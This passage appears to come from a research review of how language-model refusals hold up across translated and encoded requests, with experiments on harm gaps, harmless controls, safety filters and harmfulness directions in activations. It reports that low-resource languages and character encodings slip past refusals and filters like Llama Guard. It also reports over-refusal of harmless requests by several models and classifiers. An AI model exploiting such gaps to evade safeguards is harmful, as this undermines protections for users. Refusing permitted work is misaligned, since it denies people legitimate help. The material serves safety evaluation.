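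### Requests that lose their refusals in one language

Even where a language has little effect on average, individual requests can become much harder to handle safely. Excluding the anchors, τ outweighed the general effect of the language for 44% of requests in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The language and the type of harm together explained only 8.2% of the variation in τ, so knowing that a request is in Swahili and concerns fraud is little help in predicting how large its gap will be.

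Extra tokens don't explain the gaps either. A request that took many more tokens in translation than in English was no more likely to have a large τ.

The largest gaps were for a request about stealing a car, with a τ of 8.6 in Swahili and 8.2 in Bengali. The Bengali version asks how to warm up a car, because the translator misunderstood an English slang term. The same request had gaps of at least five in Thai, Javanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Italian. Since τ measures the difference from English, an unusually recognisable English phrase can produce a large gap in every other language.

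This one request also affects the paper's broader finding that large gaps cluster in physical crimes, with theft at the top. Of the 100 largest gaps, 18 involve theft, with an average τ of 4.0. At least seven of the 18 are the car request in different languages. Without those seven, the average for theft falls to 2.1, which is below the average for discrimination.

### How much translation quality explains

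Automatic measures of translation quality correlated only weakly with τ (about −0.10), so quality explains about 1% of the variation in the gaps. Native speakers rated all the Bengali, Chinese and Thai translations from 1 to 5, and their ratings had almost no correlation with τ.

However, a correlation over all requests is a poor way to detect a problem that affects only a few. The native speakers rated 40 of 945 translations as poor or unintelligible. The average τ for these was 0.58, compared with 0.13 for good translations. Six of the 40 had gaps among the most extreme, when about two would be expected by chance. Most gaps must have other causes, but an auditor who finds a very large one should check the translation first.

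The figure of 1% is probably also too low, because the automatic measures are unreliable. Their average correlation with native speakers' ratings was 0.29 in Bengali, 0.24 in Thai and 0.09 in Chinese. No native speaker rated the Swahili or Javanese translations, although those languages had the largest share of requests with substantial gaps.

Some accurately translated requests may seem less threatening in another culture. Native speakers examined 30 requests with perfect translations and extreme gaps, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to American Social Security numbers. They didn't examine requests with small gaps, so it's unclear whether such mismatches are more common where refusals fail.

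Gaps of this kind also appear outside safety. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested about 100 open models on translated maths problems and general-knowledge questions. After allowing for the overall difficulty of each language, it found that 48.3% of the maths problems and 31.8% of the knowledge questions were significantly harder or easier than in English. A request-specific gap in refusal may therefore reflect how translation changes any question, rather than safety training that covers too few languages.

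### How well the equation predicts new answers

The researchers hid some of the data and tested whether the equation could predict which responses were safe. Its score was the probability that it ranked a random safe response above a random unsafe one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Hidden data | Full equation | Equation without τ | Best simple method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 20% | 0.939 | 0.887 | 0.894 |
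| One whole language | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.701 |
| One whole model family | 0.834 | 0.807 | 0.863 |

When a whole language was hidden, the equation's predictions were based only on the models and requests in the other nine. It still scored 0.875, which suggests that the model and request affect the outcome more than the language does. The comparison with simple methods is less impressive than it looks, because none of them used the obvious approach of predicting a request's safety in the missing language from its average safety in the others.

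For a new family of models, the equation worked less well than looking up how often other models had responded safely to the same request in the same language. The random test was easier than it appears, because the equation could be fitted to data from the same model at a slightly different sampling setting.

### Sixteen models, five families and ten languages

The 61 configurations come from only 16 models, so they provide far fewer than 61 independent observations. Estimates of θ differed by an average of 0.04 between settings of one model, but by 0.47 between different models with similar unsafe response rates. When the researchers kept one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for 6 of the 16. Four of the models are versions of Grok, so the finding that over a third of configurations are least safe in English reflects the choice of models more than a general property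 of language models.

So few distinct models also make α hard to estimate. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted similar equations to eight English safety benchmarks and up to 192 models. The researchers split the models into two halves and took the 25 requests with the highest discrimination in one half. On one benchmark, those requests kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other half. The figure rose to 68% when the researchers added assumptions that rule out extreme values.

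The refusal equation gives each request a single discrimination value, α, for all ten languages, but Dhar and colleagues found that discrimination varies much more between languages than difficulty does. If a request separates safe models from unsafe ones sharply in English but poorly in Thai, the difference ends up in another term, such as τ. *Extending Item Response Theory for Efficient and Meaningful Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) avoids this in a test of ability by splitting discrimination into one part for content and another for language.

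θ also probably doesn't measure every aspect of safety. Models that refused one type of harm tended to refuse the others, so the researchers concluded that a single number per model was enough. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who tested a wider range of behaviour, needed three numbers: one for how strictly a model refuses, one for truthfulness and one for what they call contextual harm. On two of their benchmarks, models that refused harmful requests more often also refused harmless ones more often, with correlations of about 0.7. A high θ on MultiJail could therefore mean that a model refuses too much.

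The rarest languages are also missing. Javanese, Swahili and Bengali are all widely spoken, and the Grok models seldom failed to understand them. The reversal may not extend to languages that models understand much less well, such as Guarani or Dzongkha.

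## Refusal of encoded requests, measured with harmless controls

Like the MultiJail test of Grok, most tests of encoded requests don't include matched harmless requests. A model that refuses 99 of 100 encoded harmful requests may have recognised the harm in each of the 99, or it may refuse anything in that encoding. Distinguishing these explanations requires testing the model on harmless requests in the same encoding.

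In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked whether eleven papers that attack models with rewritten requests also included harmless rewritten requests as a control. Nine included none, and one, by Wei and colleagues, included only one. The eleventh, by Handa and colleagues, reported how often models wrongly treated harmless encoded requests as unsafe, and the rate reached 40% for one model and cipher.

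### Four models, 100 matched pairs

Zhang and colleagues ran the missing control on four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. Each model received every request both in plain text and in look-alike Unicode characters. The encoded version also had a wrapper, the text that such tests put around an encoded request.

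| Model | Plain: harmful refused | Plain: harmless refused | Harm gap (points) | Encoded: harmful refused | Encoded: harmless refused | Harm gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 82 | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 81 | 91% | 30% | 61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 79 | 93% | 48% | 45 |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 37 | 91% | 63% | 28 |

Llama's harm gap falls from 92 − 10 = 82 points to 99 − 99 = 0, while Qwen's falls from 92 − 11 = 81 to 91 − 30 = 61. A test with only harmful requests would rank Llama safest of the four on encoded text and Qwen joint last, but the harm gap ranks Qwen above Llama.

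Mistral refused only 38% of harmful requests in plain English but 91% in look-alike characters, so the encoding would seem to make it much safer if only harmful requests were tested. But its refusals of harmless requests rose even more, from 1% to 63%. Its harm gap, the difference between the two refusal rates, therefore shrank by 9 points. That drop is small enough to be chance, but the drops for the other three models are not.

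Refusal rates on harmful encoded requests differ by 8 points across the four models, compared with 57 points in plain text. Zhang and colleagues calculated that four identical models would typically differ by about 4 points on a test of this size. The models probably do differ somewhat on harmful encoded requests, but too little to rank them.

### What counted as a refusal

The judge, GPT-5 mini, had instructions to count a response as a refusal if it only repeated the request or had nothing to do with it. The refusal count therefore includes misunderstandings as well as blanket refusals. When two other models labelled a sample of the responses, one classed 63% of the judge's "refusals" as repetition or irrelevance, and the other classed 49% that way.

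Zhang and colleagues recalculated each harm gap without the responses that only repeated the encoded text. This barely changed the gaps for look-alike characters, and Llama's moved by 0.2 points. They kept irrelevant responses in, however. Llama's gap of zero is good evidence that its responses to encoded text didn't depend on whether a request was harmful, but weaker evidence that it declined 99% of the requests.

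### Can the model read the encoding?

Before interpreting each model's refusals, Zhang and colleagues asked it to restore the original text, because a model that misunderstands the requests also has a harm gap of zero. The models restored between 88% and 98% of the harmful requests written in look-alike characters. None of them could read Base64, so the Base64 results don't show whether refusal carries over to that encoding.

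Without this screen, a model can look very safe just because it can't read the encoding. On two encodings that the models couldn't decode at all, the judge recorded refusal rates near 100% for both kinds of request.

The screen also has to cover the harmless requests, because a model that decodes them less reliably might appear to refuse more of them. Decoding rates for harmful and harmless requests were within two percentage points of each other in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and encoding. The exception was Tülu 3 with look-alike characters, where it decoded 78% of the harmless requests and 88% of the harmful ones. Requests that a model fails to decode tend to count as refusals, so this difference probably makes Tülu 3's harm gap look slightly smaller than it is.

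Whether an encoding passes the screen depends on the model. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also excluded Llama 3.1 8B from a Base64 test because the model couldn't decode the text, but kept two larger models, Qwen2.5 14B and 32B. About a fifth of the Qwen models' responses to harmful Base64 requests scored above 0.3 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. This fits the prediction that larger models comply with harmful encoded requests that smaller models misunderstand, although the test had no harmless requests and the models differed in more than size.

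### The wrapper without the encoding

An encoded request differs from a plain one in its characters and in the wrapper around it. To separate the effects of these two differences, Zhang and colleagues put the wrapper around requests in ordinary English. They repeated the other conditions at the same time, so some figures differ slightly from those above.

| Model | Harmless refused: plain | Harmless refused: wrapper only | Harmless refused: encoded | Harm gap: plain | Harm gap: wrapper only | Harm gap: encoded |
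|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 83% | 99% | 83 | 16 | −1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11% | 12% | 33% | 82 | 80 | 55 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 16% | 46% | 50% | 80 | 52 | 43 |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 12% | 64% | 36 | 48 | 27 |

Llama refused 83% of harmless requests in readable English because of the text wrapped around them. This wrapper alone accounted for 67 of the 84 points that Llama's harm gap lost, before any characters were changed. The wrapper also caused most of Tülu 3's loss, but nearly all of Qwen's loss came from changing the characters.

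Llama's result therefore has little to do with rare characters. Its safety training may have included attacks with similar wording. If so, the wrapper would work like the harmless cues in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, which models learn to refuse whenever they appear. Few people have an innocent reason to send a request in this form, so a developer might accept blanket refusal. Zhang and colleagues take no position on that, but they object to a score that can't distinguish blanket refusal from recognising harm.

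### A second encoding gives a different answer

Only one of the other encodings they tried, Unicode's mathematical bold letters, passed the checks on more than one model. Llama, Qwen and Tülu 3 decoded it perfectly, but Mistral couldn't read it at all.

| Model | Look-alikes: harmful refused | Look-alikes: harmless refused | Harm gap | Bold: harmful refused | Bold: harmless refused | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
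| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 99% | 0 | 59% | 41% | 18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 33% | 59 | 86% | 9% | 77 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 93% | 51% | 42 | 44% | 6% | 38 |
| Mistral 7B | 91% | 66% | 25 | 100% | 100% | – |

Tülu 3 has similar harm gaps under the two encodings, 42 and 38 points, but for opposite reasons. It refused far too many harmless requests written in look-alike characters. With bold letters, it answered nearly all the harmless requests but refused fewer than half as many harmful ones as in plain text, as mismatched generalisation predicts. The judge counted repetition and irrelevance as refusals, so by its definition the other 56% of harmful requests in bold letters received responses that engaged with them. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many of those responses were harmful.

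When requests are written in bold letters, Llama refuses too few harmful ones and too many harmless ones. Qwen's performance barely drops.

Results from one encoding are a poor guide to results from another, and the experiment doesn't explain why they differ. People often use mathematical bold to style social media posts, so models may have seen more ordinary text in it. Words in look-alike characters take about four times as many tokens as the same words in plain English. Each encoding also had its own wrapper, and Llama in particular is sensitive to wrappers.

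### Three stages of one training recipe

Tülu 3's developers published its training recipe and the model from each stage of training, so Zhang and colleagues could repeat the look-alike test on each one. The model was trained first on example responses, then on comparisons between responses, and finally with rewards for answers that software can check.

| Stage | Plain: harmful / harmless refused | Harm gap | Encoded: harmful / harmless refused | Harm gap | Shortfall |
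|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 100% / 45% | 55 | 99% / 79% | 20 | 35 |
| Comparisons | 96% / 17% | 79 | 90% / 61% | 29 | 50 |
| Checkable rewards | 96% / 16% | 80 | 94% / 48% | 46 | 34 |

From the first stage to the last, the harm gap rose by 25 points in plain text and 26 points in look-alike characters, so the shortfall between them barely changed. Most of the improvement in both forms came from fewer refusals of harmless requests. A test using only harmful requests would have missed this improvement, because refusals of harmful encoded requests fell from 99% to 94%, which would suggest at most a slight decline in safety.

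Zhang and colleagues conclude that the recipe improves both forms in parallel and doesn't repair the damage from encoding. But the middle row shows that the second stage added 24 points in plain text and 9 in encoded text, while the third added 1 and 17. These steps have margins of error of up to about 15 points, but they don't look parallel, and the nearly equal totals may be a coincidence. The conclusion also depends on subtracting one gap from the other. As a share of the plain-text gap, the encoded gap rose from 36% to 58%, which most people would consider an improvement.

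### What this means for earlier claims

Harmless controls most seriously weaken claims that a model is safe because it refuses encoded requests. They don't refute evidence that an encoding produced a harmful answer if a reader checked that answer, but many reported attack rates rest on weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues tried an automatic judge for detecting successful attacks, and it flagged between 61% and 70% of responses to harmless plain-text requests because it was mostly detecting whether the model had answered.

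In *Recoverable but Unused*, Bin Safi (2026) avoided both problems by sorting responses into four groups. The study tested ten open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters on 200 harmful requests in each of six written forms. The forms included Arabizi (Arabic in Latin letters and digits), ITRANS (a fixed scheme for writing Hindi in Latin letters), and Leetspeak (English with digits in place of some letters).

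| Response | Arabic script | Arabizi | Hindi in Devanagari | ITRANS | Plain English | Leetspeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 93.2% | 25.4% | 92.5% | 31.8% | 98.0% | 47.8% |
| On topic | 5.6% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 8.7% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Off topic | 1.2% | 64.2% | 1.4% | 57.5% | 0.1% | 51.8% |
| Unusable | 0.1% | 5.5% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Models refused the rewritten requests much less often, but mostly produced off-topic text instead. A second judge found specific, usable harmful content in only 116 of the 12,000 responses. Llama 3.1 8B refused 9% of the ITRANS requests, so counting every other response as a successful attack would give a success rate of 91%. Only 4.5% of its responses contained usable harmful content. Ifebi and colleagues counted this way, so their success rates of 98% and 99% for romanised Korean and Hindi probably include many irrelevant responses.

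Refusals seem to rise with encoding in Zhang and colleagues' experiment and to fall in Bin Safi's. Much of the contradiction may come from labeling, because only one of the two judges labeled off-topic responses as refusals. The two experiments also used different encodings.

Bin Safi's work also shows that a model can pass a readability screen and still fail to understand the request when answering it. Qwen3 4B picked the correct meaning of an Arabizi request from four similar options 78.5% of the time, yet it refused only 5% of such requests and usually gave unrelated responses to the rest. When models first rewrote each request in its usual script and then answered the rewritten version, refusals rose in 11 of 15 combinations of model and form. Gemma 3 4B's refusal rate on ITRANS rose from 34% to 86%. That test used only harmful requests, however, so it doesn't show whether the extra step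 also leads models to refuse harmless ones.

Bin Safi sent harmless requests in Arabizi to measure understanding. The models that engaged with more of the harmless requests also refused more of the harmful ones (correlation 0.96 across ten models). This fits Millidge's view that refusal improves with comprehension, but ten models of such different sizes aren't enough to confirm it.

### Separate filters

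A chatbot that can't read a cipher tends to produce nothing useful, but a separate filter that can't read it may label the encoded request safe and pass it to a model that can read it.

*Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two open filters, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on the JailbreakBench requests in 19 encodings. Neither filter blocked more than 2 of the 100 harmful requests in any true cipher, and there was little sign that they blocked text merely for looking encoded. Harmless controls still mattered, because WildGuard blocked 25% of the harmful requests in one encoding but also blocked 45% of the harmless requests in plain text.

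Other filters do react to the form of a request. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that a filter wrongly flagged 13.9% of harmless Russian requests with disguised or altered text, compared with 1.6% of those with unaltered text. When its developers adjusted the training data to reduce one kind of error on disguised text, the other kind repeatedly got worse.

### Frontier models

The experiments with matched controls cover only small and medium-sized open models. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, made a similar comparison without matched controls, asking commercial models of the time to decode both harmful and harmless text. With a letter-shift cipher, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 99% of the harmless texts exactly but only 64% of the harmful ones. GPT-4o's rates were 90% and 76%.

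Those two drops probably have different causes. Maskey and colleagues also scored each output's overlap with the original text from 0 to 1. Claude averaged 0.65 on harmful text, about the same as its share of exact answers, so its outputs must usually have either matched the original exactly or barely overlapped with it, as a refusal would. GPT-4o averaged 0.95, so most of its failures were small errors. Claude's refusals seem to have depended on the content of the encoded text, although the harmless texts weren't matched to the harmful ones. The test also measured only whether the models decoded requests, not whether they would carry them out.

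Two papers show that the form of a request alone can trigger refusals in frontier systems. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) tested 25 models on 600 harmless logic puzzles. Claude Opus 5 refused all 120 puzzles in formal notation but accepted most of those in prose. A content filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of the 600, while Claude Opus 5.5 answered 591. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) asked models to copy a 40-digit number and choose a fruit. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 44% of the time when spaces separated the digits and never when they didn't, though the two prompts also differed in other ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 refused none of the spaced versions.

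Formal notation and spaced digits aren't strictly encodings, and neither experiment included harmful requests, so neither can measure a harm gap. *CyberDualEval* (2026) included both harmful and harmless requests, but only in plain text and only on cybersecurity. Five frontier models refused every risky request, but their rates of correct compliance ranged from 37.6% to 72.4%.

Even a full experiment on a commercial system would measure any separate classifier along with the model. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 wrote 790 refusals to 7,664 test prompts, and a classifier stopped another 794 prompts before they reached the model. The original benchmarks had labelled 517 of the stopped prompts harmless. A harm gap of zero on encoded text in such a system could therefore come from the classifier, even if the model could tell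 harmful requests from harmless ones.

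## Measurements inside models: is harm recognised but not acted on?

If a model answers a harmful request in Amharic, it may have missed the harm, or recognised it and answered anyway. A refusal rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The first problem probably requires more Amharic in training, while a small adjustment might fix the second. With an open model, researchers can look for the cause in the numbers the model computes while reading the request.

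### Activations and directions

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, 28 in Qwen2.5 7B and 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. At each layer, the model represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called the token's activation, which later layers use and modify. An activation is a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

A harmfulness direction is a direction in this space along which harmful and harmless requests differ on average. To find it, researchers run both kinds of request through the model, record the activation of the last token at one layer, and average each group. The direction is the normalised difference between the two averages,

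v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖,

where μ_H is the average for harmful requests, μ_N is the average for harmless ones, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. A request *x* with activation h(x) then gets the score

s(x) = h(x) · v.

Suppose the space has only two dimensions and the averages are (5, 2) and (1, −1). The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so *v* is (0.8, 0.6). A new request with activation (4, 1) scores 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.8.

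A direction can separate the two groups without affecting refusal. Researchers test for an effect by changing a model's activations along the direction and checking whether the model refuses more or less often.

Recognising harm and refusing may involve different directions in a model's activations. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that steering a model along the harmfulness direction could make it treat harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing whether the model judged the instructions harmful. A LessWrong post of the same name adds that a model may refuse a request it judges harmless, which might explain some blanket refusals.

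### Refusal rates and scores in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues gave three open models 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages. Most of the requests were machine translations from English.

| Model | Harmful refused: high-resource | Harmful refused: medium-resource | Harmful refused: low-resource | Harmless refused: low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
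| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

The averages combine two different failures. In Amharic, Qwen rarely refused any request (4.4% of harmful ones and 5.4% of harmless ones). In Yoruba, it often refused both kinds (43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones). The harm gap is close to zero in both languages.

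The judge, GPT-4o mini, counted irrelevant and garbled responses as non-refusals, so the fall from 87.9% to 43.9% also doesn't mean that harmful answers rose by 44 points. The judge slightly overcounted refusals, finding them in 24% of a sample of 600 responses in low-resource languages, while human annotators found them in 21%.

Aziz and colleagues then computed a single harmfulness direction from all ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in the other languages, such as Amharic. In most of them, a random harmful request outscored a random harmless one more than 85% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the models encoded nothing about harm. Even the weakest results were far above chance. Some of these languages had very low refusal rates. Changing activations along the direction also changed how often the models refused, so the direction isn't merely correlated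 with refusal.

### How scores can fall without losing the distinction

Harmful requests scored lower on average in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. If a hypothetical model refused only requests that scored above 5, a harmful request in a low-resource language could score too low to be refused.

| Language | Scores of harmful requests | Scores of harmless requests | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
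| English | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | All harmful, no harmless |
| Second language | 1, 2, 3, 4 | −5, −4, −3, −2 | None |

In each language, every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one. But in the second language both groups score below the refusal threshold of 5, so the model refuses nothing. Lowering the threshold to 0 for that language would make the model refuse only the harmful requests, without it having to learn anything new about harm.

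Real scores overlap, and a model has no explicit threshold. Still, when Aziz and colleagues strengthened the direction, refusals of harmful requests in low-resource languages rose. It also took more strengthening to reach the highest refusal rate in these languages than in high-resource ones. We would expect this if the scores were too low.

### Recalibration with 64 examples

Aziz and colleagues used this to build a fix that leaves the model's weights unchanged. They trained a small classifier to label requests as harmful or harmless from the model's activations, using data from the ten high-resource languages. They then added 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language to the training data and reset the classifier's threshold. When the classifier labelled a request harmful, the software pushed the model's activations towards refusal. Otherwise, it pushed them away from refusal.

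The next table shows the average harm gap over six low-resource languages, in percentage points.

| Model | Unmodified | Classifier without target-language examples | Classifier with 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

With the 64 examples, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 9.9% to 12.7%. Two earlier methods, adapted to the same data, reached average harm gaps of 33.6 and 6.8 points. The examples mattered most for Llama, which without them did worse than the unmodified model.

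The repair is incomplete, since 67.2% is still about 20 points below the rate in high-resource languages. Of the harmful requests that still weren't refused, the classifier had missed 94% in Gemma but correctly flagged 68% in Qwen, where the push towards refusal didn't work. For Qwen in Amharic, for example, the classifier flagged 84% of harmful requests, but 52% of all harmful requests were flagged and still weren't refused. A better classifier threshold could therefore help Gemma but wouldn't do much for Qwen.

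Machine translation doesn't seem to explain the classifier's success. Aziz and colleagues also tried the method on harmful requests in Indonesian and related languages that native speakers had written or edited. Refusals rose from 6% to 68% for Qwen, from 15% to 89% for Gemma and from 16% to 60% for Llama. Pushing every request towards refusal, whatever the classifier predicted, produced rates two to four points higher. The experiment included no harmless requests, so it can't show that the method increases refusals only for harmful ones.

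Aziz and colleagues also report that the repair preserved the models' general ability, based on scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test that barely changed. Those scores were between 23% and 35% in the four low-resource languages tested. Guessing would score 25% on the four-option questions, so the test could detect little loss of ability. The low scores may partly reflect how the test was run, since Gemma scored only 29% in Swahili but could still distinguish harmful requests, of which it refused 86%, from harmless ones, of which it refused 1%.

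### Shared directions but weaker separation

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had already compared refusal directions across 14 languages, using the same three models and several others. The directions computed for each language were roughly parallel. A direction from English, German, Chinese or Thai also affected refusals in the other languages.

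They explain failures to refuse outside English by weaker separation between harmful and harmless requests. Their measure is the silhouette score. For each request it compares *a*, the average distance to requests in the same group, with *b*, the average distance to requests in the other group:

(b − a) / max(a, b).

The average over all requests is close to 1 for two tight, distant groups and close to 0 for groups that overlap.

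| Model | English | German | Thai | Chinese | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

English has the best separation in every model, but the scores for other languages don't predict refusal well. Llama's score is higher in Yoruba than in German, yet it failed to refuse 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. Qwen shows the same reversal. Gemma is the only model in which Yoruba has both the weakest separation and the fewest refusals. Wang and colleagues attribute the anomaly to harmful Yoruba requests being tightly clustered.

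The silhouette score can be low even when a harmfulness direction separates harmful from harmless inputs well. The score uses distances in all dimensions, so differences unrelated to harm, such as topic or length, can make the groups less distinct. Measuring along one direction ignores most of that variation. The weak separation that Wang and colleagues measured is therefore compatible with the strong separation that Aziz and colleagues found along a single direction.

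Another observation from the same study fits the idea that the scores are too low. In a plot of the activations, harmful requests that a model had answered lay between the harmless requests and the harmful ones it had refused. Moving the activations of the answered requests towards those of the refused ones restored at least 75% of refusals for every model in each of six languages.

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, also found a harmfulness direction shared across languages in Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major Indian languages. In the middle of the network, the directions for Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the English one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. But before normalisation, the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless text was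 only 59% to 67% as long as in English. The model seems to encode harm in the same way in all six languages, but more weakly in the Indian ones.

### Bashkir, Tajik and Belarusian

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language that Wang and colleagues tested. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated their procedure on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik to see whether other low-resource languages behave the same way.

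| Language | Harmful requests not refused | Same, with the English direction strengthened | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | – | 0.36 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.17 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | – | 0.09 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.05 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.07 |

Strengthening the English direction nearly eliminated failures to refuse in Belarusian and halved them in Bashkir and Tajik. The model can evidently still refuse many of the requests in Bashkir and Tajik, despite any weaknesses in those languages.

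The directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik had much less effect. Ivanova concludes that neither reliably influences refusal in any language. But a change along the Tajik direction raised the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse from 25% to 72% in Belarusian and from 5% to 33% in English. The Bashkir direction barely changed the English rate. These figures better fit her other conclusion, that transfer between languages is a matter of degree.

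Wang and colleagues' method may have weakened the two directions. They built each language's direction only from harmful requests that the model was inclined to refuse. In a language where the model refuses about one request in ten, this leaves few examples, so their average is noisy.

Comparing directions at only one layer can also miss a similarity that exists at another. Ivanova compared directions mainly at layer 30, where the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one, with a cosine of about −0.01. The Bashkir direction matched the English one best around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction matched it best around layers 20 to 25.

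The quality of the machine translations is also uncertain. Ivanova checked them using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, without native speakers of the three target languages, and was least confident about Bashkir.

### Little alignment in four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) reports the most negative results, from tests in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful questions and wrote localised versions. The next table gives the cosine similarity between each language's direction and the English direction for the literal translations.

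| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.07 | −0.02 | −0.15 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.15 | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.04 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.14 |

They also measured how much of the English difference each language retained,

100 × (r_EN · r_L) / (r_EN · r_EN),

where r_EN and r_L are the differences between harmful and harmless averages in English and in language *L*, before normalisation. The result was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception was Llama in Swahili, at 27%.

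Oppong and colleagues conclude that there is no universal representation of harm in these languages. But their harmless prompts, which weren't translations of one another, came from a safety dataset for English, a collection of parallel sentences for Twi, and general instruction datasets for the other three languages. The difference between harmful and harmless averages in Twi therefore includes any difference between questions and ordinary sentences, as well as the difference in harm.

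The choice of harmless prompts could make the cosine between the two languages' differences low even if the model encodes harm identically in both languages. Suppose harm shifts activations by one unit in the same direction in both languages. The choice of harmless prompts adds a three-unit shift in each language, and these two added shifts are perpendicular to the harm shift and to each other. Each total difference then has length √(1² + 3²) = √10, and the two share only the harm component, so their cosine is 1 / (√10 × √10) = 0.1.

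This problem can't explain why Swahili aligned with English in Llama and Hausa did not, because the harmless prompts for both languages came from the same collection. Aziz and colleagues also found that Llama refused harmful requests more often in Swahili (39%) than in Amharic (10%), so the cosine may reflect a real difference in how well the model handles these languages.

The directions for the literal and localised versions of the questions had cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996. Oppong and colleagues take this as a sign that the model represents the two versions similarly. But they subtracted the same harmless average from both, which makes the directions more alike whatever the model understands. Some localised versions also differed from the literal ones by only a word or two. In one Swahili pair, the only change was from *bandia* to *feki*, which both mean "fake".

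### Separation and angle measure different things

A direction can separate harmful and harmless requests in a language even if it's nearly perpendicular to that language's own direction. If θ is the angle between the English direction and r_L, the gap between the two groups' average scores on the English direction is

‖r_L‖ cos θ.

Suppose r_L has length 20 and the cosine is 0.15, so the gap is 3. If scores within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a harmful request will outscore a harmless one about 98% of the time. So a small positive cosine is not evidence that the English direction fails to separate harmful from harmless requests.

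A negative cosine means that harmful requests score lower on average than harmless ones. Oppong and colleagues report a cosine of −0.15 for Llama in Amharic, and slightly negative cosines for Qwen in Amharic and Swahili. Aziz and colleagues tested both models in both languages and found that harmful requests usually scored higher than harmless ones. These results can't both hold for the same requests, layer and direction.

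Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages instead of using English alone, but that should make little difference if the directions for high-resource languages are nearly parallel. The layers can't explain the conflict for Qwen either, since one group read its activations at layer 15 and the other at layer 16. For Llama the layers were 10 and 16, which might matter more. The choice of requests is the likeliest explanation, especially the harmless ones:

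| Study | What it compared | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Aziz and colleagues | Scores on a direction pooled from ten languages | Ordinary instructions, the same in every language |
| Wang and colleagues | A separate direction for each language | Ordinary instructions, the same in every language |
| Ivanova | A separate direction for each language | Ordinary instructions, the same in every language |
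| Oppong and colleagues | English direction with each language's own | Different collections for different languages |
| Ifebi and colleagues | Classifiers trained separately for each language | Matched to each harmful request |
| Kompella and Mahajan | A separate direction for each language | Matched to each harmful request |

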